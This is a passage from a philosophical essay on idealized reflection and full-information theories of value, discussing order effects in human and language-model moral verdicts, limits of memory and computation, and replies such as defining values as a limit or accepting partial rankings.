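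However, the 2015 study did not replicate the earlier result about principles. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at similar rates whether they saw Switch first (59%) or second (62%). This gives some reason to hope that a reflector's general principles are steadier than its verdicts on cases. The choice of cases still had some effect on another principle. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that it is better to cause harm face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

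### Are these effects a problem?

Two articles in the journal *Synthese* criticized this line of research. Horne and Livengood argued that most such studies can't distinguish bias from learning. If participants judge each case as soon as they have read it, those who see Switch second may already have learned from Push that there is a question about using people as means. To find a genuine order effect, researchers should ask for verdicts only after participants have read all the cases.

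Schwitzgebel replied that philosophers were unlikely to learn anything important from cases they already knew. He added that he and Cushman had asked about the doctrine of double effect only after participants had seen both cases, so that result met the critics' standard. But that result did not replicate in 2015. The evidence that order changes philosophers' immediate verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their views once they have seen everything, which is what matters for a reflector.

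Horne and Livengood also noted that perception has order effects, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agreed that the existence of an effect proves little and that its size matters. The difference of 21 percentage points for Push and Switch implies that order affected at least about a fifth of participants. It may have affected more, since shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, but the results are also compatible with most people being unaffected.

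In the other article, Regina Rini found it puzzling that experts should show any order effect. If someone asked Peter Singer whether we should save a drowning child but ignore distant poverty, he would simply remember what he has said for decades. Perhaps the philosophers who changed their answers had no settled view on the trolley problem, in which case their instability is harmless unless they build theories on those answers. The 2015 study counts against this, because philosophers who reported a stable opinion were just as easily affected. Rini answered that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, and that researchers should test philosophers who rely on these judgments in their work. That would be a better test, though it may be hard to find enough such philosophers.

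Schwitzgebel and Cushman worry that a person may lean one way on one occasion and the other way on the next, depending on whether they read Push or Switch first. They don't suggest that the order changes anyone's opinion permanently. Even a temporary effect would be serious for a reflector whose verdict other people intend to act on, because those people might stop the reflection on either occasion.

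### When a verdict changes the arguments

Someone who reads a dozen arguments before deciding may do more than add them up. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999), students judged an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company, had collapsed after an investor posted a negative message about it online, and it was suing him for libel. Each side made six arguments. For example, Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, while the investor compared it to a telephone system, which isn't.

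The students rated the same points twice, first in unrelated contexts before they heard about the lawsuit, and again after reading the case. They split 26 to 22 in favour of Quest over the investor, yet three-quarters rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of the points had shifted to fit the verdict they were reaching. Students who were coming to favour Quest rated the newspaper comparison higher than before and the telephone comparison lower.

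Holyoak and Simon varied the order of the arguments in this experiment to keep it from biasing the results, and didn't test its effect. But the experiment suggests how order could matter. If the first few arguments make one verdict look likely, the reader may judge the remaining arguments by whether they fit it. Each argument would then change the odds by an amount that depended on which way the reader was already leaning, whereas each result in the Bayesian example multiplied the odds by a fixed number.

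Two further findings make this more worrying for a long reflection. The students' verdict influenced how they decided a later case about different legal issues, so an early decision can affect later ones. The students also misremembered their original ratings as closer to their final views than they had been, so a reflector might sincerely report that it had always found the winning arguments convincing.

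### Language models as reflectors

If an AI system carries out the reflection by simulating a person, order effects in language models matter as well as those in people. Several relevant studies appeared in 2026, although most of the models tested are weaker than those now available.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked models to decide 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Each model received the facts and one argument for each side, written by other models. Across 20 models and settings, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in between 11% and 58% of trials. Deciding by coin toss would change the winner about half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision least often, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model run with minimal reasoning, changed its decision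 most often.

Three of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured the party presented first, and five consistently favoured the party presented second. In the other 12, verdicts changed in both directions, so a curator couldn't correct for the effect just by allowing for a known bias.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suttle and Lillis checked this by repeatedly asking the models for verdicts without showing them any arguments. With its larger thinking budget, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, so the 11% of verdicts that Gemini changed when the order changed could be mostly chance. Chance can't explain the result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time with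 the same budget but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed.

Reversing the order of just two options can also change which moral values a model seems to hold. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models read pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and choose the worse one in each pair. The wrongdoing in each story violated a different principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, so the researchers could infer from the choices how a model ranked the principles. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the stories within each pair changed the ranking or where the choices failed to form one. In one set, Grok ranked a principle as the most serious of seven in one order and the second least serious in the other. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and might have been more consistent if they had been allowed to reason.

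The order of a model's own output may matter too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports tests of four models on everyday conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The tests varied the task format, including whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between structured formats, while small edits to the story, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. A model that states its verdict first may be explaining a decision it has already made, much as List's reasoners are bound by their earlier verdicts.

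Developers can train models to be less sensitive to order, but this doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to write better arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, using the model itself as the judge. Reversing the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous moral cases before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, accepted users' descriptions of a situation more readily, and was slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. This is not very surprising, since a model that always chose the more cautious option would never be affected by order, even when that option was wrong.

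### Trying many orders

Researchers could test for order effects as they would for differences between digests, by giving copies of a simulated reflector the same inputs in different orders. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders. If five of them are replies to the other five, one each, and every reply has to come after the argument it answers, 113,400 orders remain.

Running the reflection with a thousand random orders, rather than every possible order, would be enough to estimate to within about three percentage points how often the reflector reaches a given conclusion, whether there are ten arguments or 50. A thousand runs could still require a lot of computation if each one simulated years of thought.

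Deciding what to do with the results is harder. The obvious rule, accepting whatever the reflector concludes in most orders, can produce a contradiction. Marta accepts p in four of the six orders, "if p then q" in four, and not-q in four. Each statement therefore has majority support, but the three can't all be true. This is the contradiction Marta started with, and it returns for the same reason that a government of consistent people can contradict itself when it votes on each statement separately.

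One could avoid this by counting only the verdict each order gives on the final question. In two of the six orders, Marta concludes that meat from intensive farms is wrong, so the majority verdict would be that it isn't. But the count depends on how the curator divides up the argument. Suppose the curator splits the case against the meat into five premises, each of which Marta finds attractive and needs in order to reach the conclusion. She now accepts the conclusion only if her contrary feeling comes last, which happens in one order in six instead of one in three. The split gives her more places to reject the argument without making it any weaker.

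Averaging can also hide the problem. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's choices across all the story sets and both orders, four of the five models seemed to have a neat ranking of moral principles, and these four rankings were very similar. But the combined rankings did not match those in the individual sets. An average over many orders might likewise describe values that the reflector did not hold under any single order.

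### Keeping only what every order supports

A more cautious rule is to keep only the conclusions that the reflector reaches in every order. In the Bayesian example with the extra rule, Marta ends with a probability of either 0.75 or 0.6, so she could keep the conclusion that pigs are more likely than not to feel dread, but she would have to drop the claim that the probability is at least 0.7. The remaining conclusions can't contradict one another, because the reflector accepted all of them together in each order. This rule is similar to Yudkowsky's proposal to act only where people agree.

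Requiring a conclusion to hold under every order may leave the reflector with few answers to the questions that led someone to consult it. None of Marta's three statements holds under all six orders. List describes a similar drawback for groups that require unanimity, where any member can block a decision. Here, a single unusual order could block a conclusion. A sample of orders might also miss the unusual one. If one order in a thousand leads to a different conclusion, a thousand random trials would have a 37% chance of missing it.

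A high threshold short of unanimity could be a compromise. List showed how high it has to be to guarantee that a group of consistent members won't contradict itself. With three separate yes-or-no questions, a statement needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members, and with ten it needs more than nine-tenths. If we treat orders as voters again, Marta's statements each get exactly two-thirds, so they fail. For a reflection on hundreds of questions, the threshold would be close to unanimity.

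If the reflector reaches the same conclusion under every order of presentation, the curator's choice of order wasn't responsible for it. The conclusion could still be wrong. A committed slaveholder might defend slavery whichever abolitionist pamphlet he read first.

### Going back over early verdicts

The most direct remedy is to let the reflector change its earlier verdicts. If Marta drops her rule about settling questions at 0.7 and looks at both experiments again, she returns to 0.6. Order matters in List's model because people never revise their earlier verdicts, which reflective equilibrium already allows them to do.

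Giving priority to the newest statement wouldn't remove the effect of order. Marta would keep whichever of her three statements came last and give up one of the other two, so the curator would put the favoured statement last instead of first. To avoid this, she has to consider all the conflicting statements together and decide which is the least credible.

Holyoak and Simon's experiments with students suggest that a reflector may find it difficult to reconsider its early verdicts, because by then it may have re-rated the arguments to fit those verdicts and forgotten that it ever saw the arguments differently. A written record of its first reactions would help, as would a fresh copy of the reflector that received all the material but didn't know what the original had decided. But reconsidering wouldn't always lead to a single answer. In Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium,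 the reflector can revise everything and may still settle on either of two equally good positions.

The curator could also choose a defensible order. List thinks that giving priority to earlier statements is most reasonable when the order reflects how much weight they deserve. A curator might present well-established facts before disputed principles, or begin with the reflector's firmest judgments. Putting facts first is sensible, because few people think that a moral principle should overrule facts about what happens on farms. But to order moral judgments by weight, the curator would have to rank them before the reflection that was supposed to settle their weight, and starting with the firmest would favour whatever the reflector was brought up to believe.

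Researchers may learn more by using order effects to find conflicts than by averaging them away. If two orders lead a reflector like List's to opposite verdicts, his theorem implies that some of its initial dispositions conflict. Researchers could then search for the smallest set of statements that can't all be true and ask the reflector which one to give up. Marta would see her view of animals' pain, the link to farming and her feeling about meat side by side, but she might still not know which to give up. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people who discover such an inconsistency are often unsure how to resolve it, and Gold and List cite evidence that some people keep their inconsistent preferences even after the inconsistency is pointed out.

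## Whether a bounded mind can take in everything

Only a mind that could consider all the relevant material could find every conflict in a person's views and compare every way to resolve each one. When Rawls introduced wide reflective equilibrium, he questioned whether the idea of "all" possible principles and arguments was well defined, and added that even if it was, "we cannot examine each of them".

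Even if the reflector had unlimited time to examine every argument on a list, someone would still have to choose what goes on the list. Anyone can turn a valid argument into a new one by adding an idle premise or splitting a step in two, so there are infinitely many arguments about eating meat. Most of these are worthless, but a curator who left them out would have to judge which arguments matter, and would still miss those that nobody has thought of yet. In 1800, for example, someone could have read everything written on the moral status of animals without finding an argument based on Darwin's theory of evolution.

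### Human time and memory

In a 1995 article on full-information theories of a person's good, the philosopher Don Loeb focused on the limits of human ability. He argued that learning enough about all the lives open to someone would take many lifetimes. Repeating the information could make the person bored, bitter or indifferent, and each new batch might change their mind again. Loeb also rejected Brandt's solution of using only the science of the person's own day, because it makes what is good for someone depend too much on when they live.

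Research on memory supports Loeb's doubts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, people can hold an estimated four to nine items in short-term memory. They can hold more by grouping items, so that "yellow" and "dog" become one yellow dog, but they can hold only a few groups at once.

In long-term memory, practising some facts can weaken memory of others. In a 1999 experiment, Macrae and MacLeod gave people 20 facts about an invented island, and some of them practised ten of the facts. They remembered those ten better than people who hadn't practised, but remembered the other ten worse. If moral arguments work the same way, Marta, the meat-eater, could weaken her memory of the case for eating meat just by going over the case against it. Memories also change with time. When Frederic Bartlett had British readers retell a Canadian Aboriginal story at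 longer and longer intervals, they dropped details and turned canoes into boats. After ten years of reading, a reflector would partly be weighing their own reconstructions of the arguments.

A defender of full information will say that the theory doesn't assume ordinary human memory. Loeb answers that the laws of psychology don't allow for a human being without these limits. This seems hasty, since nothing in physics prevents someone from enlarging a brain. But such changes raise a difficulty that David Velleman had already pointed out in his criticism of Brandt. There may be many ways to alter a person so that they could know everything, and the altered people might want different things. "What Marta would want if she knew everything" may therefore have no single answer until someone chooses how to alter her.

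### Knowing what other lives are like

Even a perfect memory for facts might not be enough. To say which life would be best for someone, the reflector has to know what each life would be like for the person living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considered the ways a reflector could learn this, found a problem with each, and argued that the full-information approach is unworkable.

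Some things about a life are hard to learn except by living it, even if the reflector reads reports about it. A man without children can read every study and novel about fatherhood and still be surprised by it when he becomes a father.

The reflector could instead live the lives one after another and remember them all. But earlier lives would affect how the later ones felt. Suppose one option is the life of a woman who never leaves her village and is content there, partly because she can't picture anything else. A reflector who remembers living in a hundred cities can't have her experience. They would learn only what village life is like for someone who has lived elsewhere.

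Amnesia would let the reflector experience each life as it should feel. The reflector would forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But the reflector would then have to compare the lives from a point of view that belongs to none of them. Remembering the village woman's contentment alongside the hundred cities may be quite unlike feeling it. Sobel also worried that the process might drive the reflector insane.

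Asking the person living each life for a verdict wouldn't help, because in each life they might prefer the other. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and will wish they were married if they stay single.

Sobel may be asking too much of a comparison. Nobody can fully taste strawberry and chocolate ice cream at the same moment, yet people compare them from memory with little difficulty. The reflector's task would also be easier if it were only to decide which life felt better from the inside. Reflectors could revisit any two lives as often as they liked, and amnesia would make every visit like the first, so they wouldn't get bored as Loeb feared. This seems a reasonable way to measure enjoyment, but the most enjoyable life open to someone might be that of a cheerful murderer. The reflector is supposed to work out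 whether such a life is worth wanting, which requires some standpoint from which to judge it.

### Traits that exclude each other

Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could occupy such a standpoint. Her 1995 article "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (reviewed in Norlin 1995) contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing whether to be sympathetic to other people or stubbornly obtuse about them also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to lose. To appreciate either life fully, a person already has to be somewhat like someone who lives it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that they might have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

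Norlin fairly objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Some people are callous at twenty and kind at fifty, and they seem to understand both ways of living. But they make the comparison as kind people. They may well be right to prefer kindness, but a subjectivist can't say so without explaining why the fifty-year-old's opinion counts for more than the twenty-year-old's.

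In her other argument, Rosati assumes that the adviser exists but challenges its authority. She thinks that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a man freely tells his friends about their faults. His adviser must empathize with the friends to grasp how much this hurts them, and so may want him to stop. But if the man himself lacks empathy, he may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself is obsessed with chocolate.

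Railton's distinction between the two selves handles the pie example, because the informed self knows that the actual self hates chocolate and would recommend something else. The friends example is harder, since the disagreement there is about what matters. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted. Psychologists could find out whether people would listen, but that wouldn't settle whether those who refused were making a mistake.

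Sobel also suggests that an informed self used to far greater powers might see the actual person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. The adviser would then be reacting to the powers it would lose, rather than to how good the person's life is. A designer could perhaps remove that reaction, or the adviser could recommend giving the person the same powers instead. Either way, the designer must decide which of the adviser's attitudes to trust.

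### A mind the size of a galaxy

Joe Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read person. He imagines a version of himself with a brain as large as a galaxy, which shows him its favourite world. There, intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for, which the larger mind hesitantly describes as a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious.

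Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies. The larger mind tells him that choosing the puppies would be an enormous mistake. He knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced that mind, but he can't tell from this whether it has discovered something precious or simply stopped caring about what he cares about.

Carlsmith then asks the same question about a dog. Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog would ask what it would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain. One difference is that people can want to understand more and can ask for help. That gives Carlsmith some reason to trust the first few steps of his own enlargement, when he can still follow what he is learning, but much less reason to trust a mind whose main concepts he can't understand.

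### Checking 138 beliefs

Suppose the reflector doesn't try to live other lives and only wants to check that their own beliefs are consistent. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how long this could take using a truth table. The table has one row for every combination of true and false among the basic beliefs, and a set of beliefs is consistent if all of them are true in at least one row. Two basic beliefs need four rows, three need eight, and each further basic belief doubles the number.

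A truth table for 138 logically independent beliefs has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. After 20 billion years, it wouldn't have finished. A machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more beliefs in the same time.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example with 140 beliefs and describes the rows as pairs of beliefs. But 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could check in a few weeks. That wouldn't show that the beliefs are consistent, because beliefs can conflict as a group even if every pair is consistent, as Marta's three views about animals' pain and meat from intensive farms did.

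Cherniak's figure applies to one very slow method. Modern programs can often check thousands of sentences quickly by skipping combinations that an earlier step has ruled out. It also helps that most beliefs have little to do with one another. Marta's opinions about pigs, for example, rarely interact with her opinions about parking. But the general problem is NP-complete, so a method guaranteed to be fast in every case would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. An exact check may therefore work well for one reflector and never finish for another.

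Approximate checks take much less computation. A computer could check all 428,536 sets of three beliefs out of 138 almost instantly. This would find Marta's conflict but miss one that appears only among four beliefs together. Unlike most people, a reflector who passed the test could say that no three of their beliefs were jointly inconsistent.

Limits on computation matter even to someone who has all the facts. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) describes a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of two is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. In the example, the digit isn't 1, so the box is the better choice. Someone who knows the rule and understands square roots has enough information to work this out, but hardly anyone knows the digit.

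So a curator could give a reflector every fact and still leave them ignorant of most of what the facts imply. Lipman also notes that a person like this may react differently to two logically equivalent statements because they don't realize the statements are equivalent. The form of the inputs can therefore matter even to a reflector who reasons carefully and isn't drawn to vivid stories.

### Finding the most coherent position

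A consistency check only rules positions out. A reflector looking for equilibrium also has to find the position in which their judgments fit together best, and this is a hard problem too.

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, uses language models to turn an argument into a network of statements. Each link between two statements has a weight from −1, if they conflict, to +1, if they support each other. The program divides the statements into an accepted group and a rejected group. It scores a division by adding up the weights of the links between the two groups and reversing the sign, so a division scores well if it separates statements that conflict and keeps together statements that support each other.

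Suppose Marta considers three statements:

- a: An animal's pain matters as much as equal human pain.
- b: Eating meat from intensive farms is wrong.
- c: There is nothing wrong with her Sunday roast, which comes from an intensive farm.

Say that a and b support each other (+1), while c conflicts with both (−1 each). If she puts a and b in one group and c in the other, the score is −(−1 − 1) = 2. If she separates b from the other two, it is −(1 − 1) = 0. Separating a also gives 0, and so does keeping all three together. The best division therefore puts c on its own. But the score is the same whether she accepts a and b and rejects c, or accepts c and rejects a and b, so she can't decide which group to believe by coherence alone.

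Huntsman breaks such ties by giving priority to statements with independent support. One of his examples has six statements about ending the war in Ukraine, drawn from a White House meeting in 2025. A program can easily try all 32 ways to divide them. He accepts one side of the best division because it contains a factual statement about Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory. Rawls gives considered judgments a similar priority, but Marta may be equally confident about the pain and the roast.

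Each additional statement doubles the number of divisions, and Huntsman identifies finding the best one as MAX-CUT, an NP-hard problem. Programs can solve it exactly for small networks and approximately for larger ones. At least one best division always exists, so the goal is coherent even when nobody can find that division. Several divisions may also tie for best. In a larger network based on Thucydides' dialogue between the Athenians and the people of Melos, a few statements could go on either side without changing the score.

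Even a close approximation of the most coherent position may give the wrong verdict on a particular question. Suppose the best position that condemns eating meat scores 100 for coherence and the best position that permits it scores 97. A method that guarantees at least 95% of the highest score could return either. Huntsman suggests giving the high-scoring positions probabilities instead of reporting only one, which would at least show that the question was close.

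In Beisbart and colleagues' model with seven sentences, gradual adjustment nearly always found a best state. They could confirm this only because the model was small enough for them to compute the best state separately. With ten thousand sentences, a reflector might reach a stable position with no way to find out whether a better one existed.

### Impossible for a person, or for anyone

Many of these difficulties arise because human minds are limited. Marta can't read a million articles, but a mind that has read them is logically possible. Other difficulties would remain however large the mind became. For example, nobody can experience first love while remembering an earlier love.

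Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that the idea of a perfectly rational agent who knows everything is incoherent, not just beyond human reach. Such an agent would already know what it was going to do. But deliberating about whether to do something makes sense only if the agent isn't already certain, on other grounds, of what it will do. If Marta had learned from a perfect brain scan that she would give up meat tomorrow, there would seem to be nothing left for her to decide. An agent who knew everything would be in this position with every choice, so it could never rationally deliberate, and an agent is supposed to be something that deliberates.

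Baker allows that people can know what they will do because they have decided to do it. But he objects that a being who knew everything would also know what it would do in ways that didn't depend on its decision.

One could give the reflector every fact except those about its own future choices. Baker thinks a philosopher who wants to explain all reasons for action in terms of an ideal agent can't do this. The philosopher can't exclude those facts as irrelevant, because learning them might change how the agent responds to everything else. But someone choosing inputs for a practical purpose can leave them out. Baker leaves open whether his argument also applies to narrower theories, such as Railton's account of a person's good.

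### Four replies

Defenders of idealized reflection can respond to these limits in at least four ways. The table shows roughly which difficulties each reply would remove if it worked.

| Difficulty | Enhance the reflector | Define the result as a limit | Accept a partial ranking | Ask only for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much to read and remember | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Too much to compute | A little | In principle | Mostly | Yes |
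| "All arguments" isn't well defined | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Lives that one mind can't compare | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Foreknowledge of one's own verdict | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An unrecognizable adviser | Makes it worse | Makes it worse | No | Mostly |

Giving the reflector more memory and speed could answer Loeb's objections about human capacities, but would help little with the hardest computations. Greater intelligence could also produce an adviser like Carlsmith's, whom the actual person has no way to assess. Enlarging the mind gradually, with each version approving the next, might help the person keep up with the changes. But a long series of approvals can end in a result the first version would have rejected.

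The reflector could also use many minds instead of one large one. Each of a thousand copies could live a single life, and the copies could then vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. No copy would need amnesia or have to be both kind and obtuse. However, no copy would know what all the lives were like, and the result would depend on the voting rule and on which copies were included. If most of the lives open to someone would drive them mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad.

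A defender could define a person's values as the limit that their verdicts approach as they reflect for longer and longer, just as the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on gets as close to 1 as anyone likes without reaching it. Nobody would have to finish reflecting, and no version of the reflector would have to know everything.

Logicians have made something like this precise for reasoning about facts. Lakemeyer et al. (2026) describe a series of belief levels. At level 0, a reasoner believes every sentence it started with, and higher levels can add more of what follows from those sentences. A computer can work out the beliefs at any given level in a manageable time, and everything that follows from the original sentences appears at some level.

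This works because the reasoner keeps all its beliefs as it moves from one level to the next. In moral reflection, a later argument can overturn an earlier verdict. Marta may condemn eating meat after the first argument, accept it after the reply, and condemn it again after the reply to the reply. If this never stops, her verdicts have no limit. Even if they have one, she can't prove it by reflecting for a finite time, since a verdict that lasts a thousand years might still change later.

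Carlsmith runs into the same problem when he tries to specify an ideal procedure. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another group of copies to check each step. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number. Taking a limit would end the game only if the copies' answers eventually stopped changing.

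The reflector needs only a partial ranking of possible lives and policies. Perhaps nobody can say whether the village woman's life is better than a life spent in a hundred cities, but both are better than a life of untreated pain. Carlsmith similarly expects that hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else.

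Such rankings are awkward to use because rough equality, unlike equality, doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. A reflector might judge life X roughly equal to Y, and Y roughly equal to Z, and still be sure that X is better than Z. Giving each life two points for a win and one for a tie would force an order. X would get three points, Y two and Z one, which ranks X above Y even though the reflector never judged X to be better. It would be more honest to report only that X is better than Z. That would be enough to rule out terrible choices, but people are most likely to want help with close ones. An AI that had to act would need another rule for close choices, such as keeping both options open where it can.

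The most modest reply is to give up on an ideal reflector and ask only for better-informed views than people have now. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that required a person to know all she can know, rather than all there is to know. Rosati's own standard is that the person is calm and aware of the available information.

The economist Herbert Simon made a similar change to the theory of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace economists' perfectly rational agent with one whose information and computing power an actual organism could have. Cherniak likewise required a rational agent to make some, but not all, of the inferences its beliefs support.

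This reply avoids the incoherence Baker describes and keeps the adviser recognizable. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. He says he trusts the ghost more because it is ordinary.

Moving closer to an ideal doesn't always improve a person's judgment. If Marta read only the half of the literature that defends eating meat, she would know more than before but might judge worse. She could also resolve a contradiction between two beliefs by dropping the true one. Idealized reflectors are usually compared to frictionless models in physics, which are good first approximations because physicists know how to add friction later. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting how far a half-informed reflector's verdict will be from a fully informed one's.

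Asking only for improvement also means that a missing fact could overturn the verdict, and ruling that out was the best reason for supplying everything. The curator again has to decide when the reflector has learned enough. If the reflector is simulated, the curator could at least test that decision by letting several copies continue with different new material. If many of them changed their minds about meat within a year, the original reflection was too short. If none did, another year might still have changed the verdict, but Marta would have a better reason to act on it than on her present opinion.
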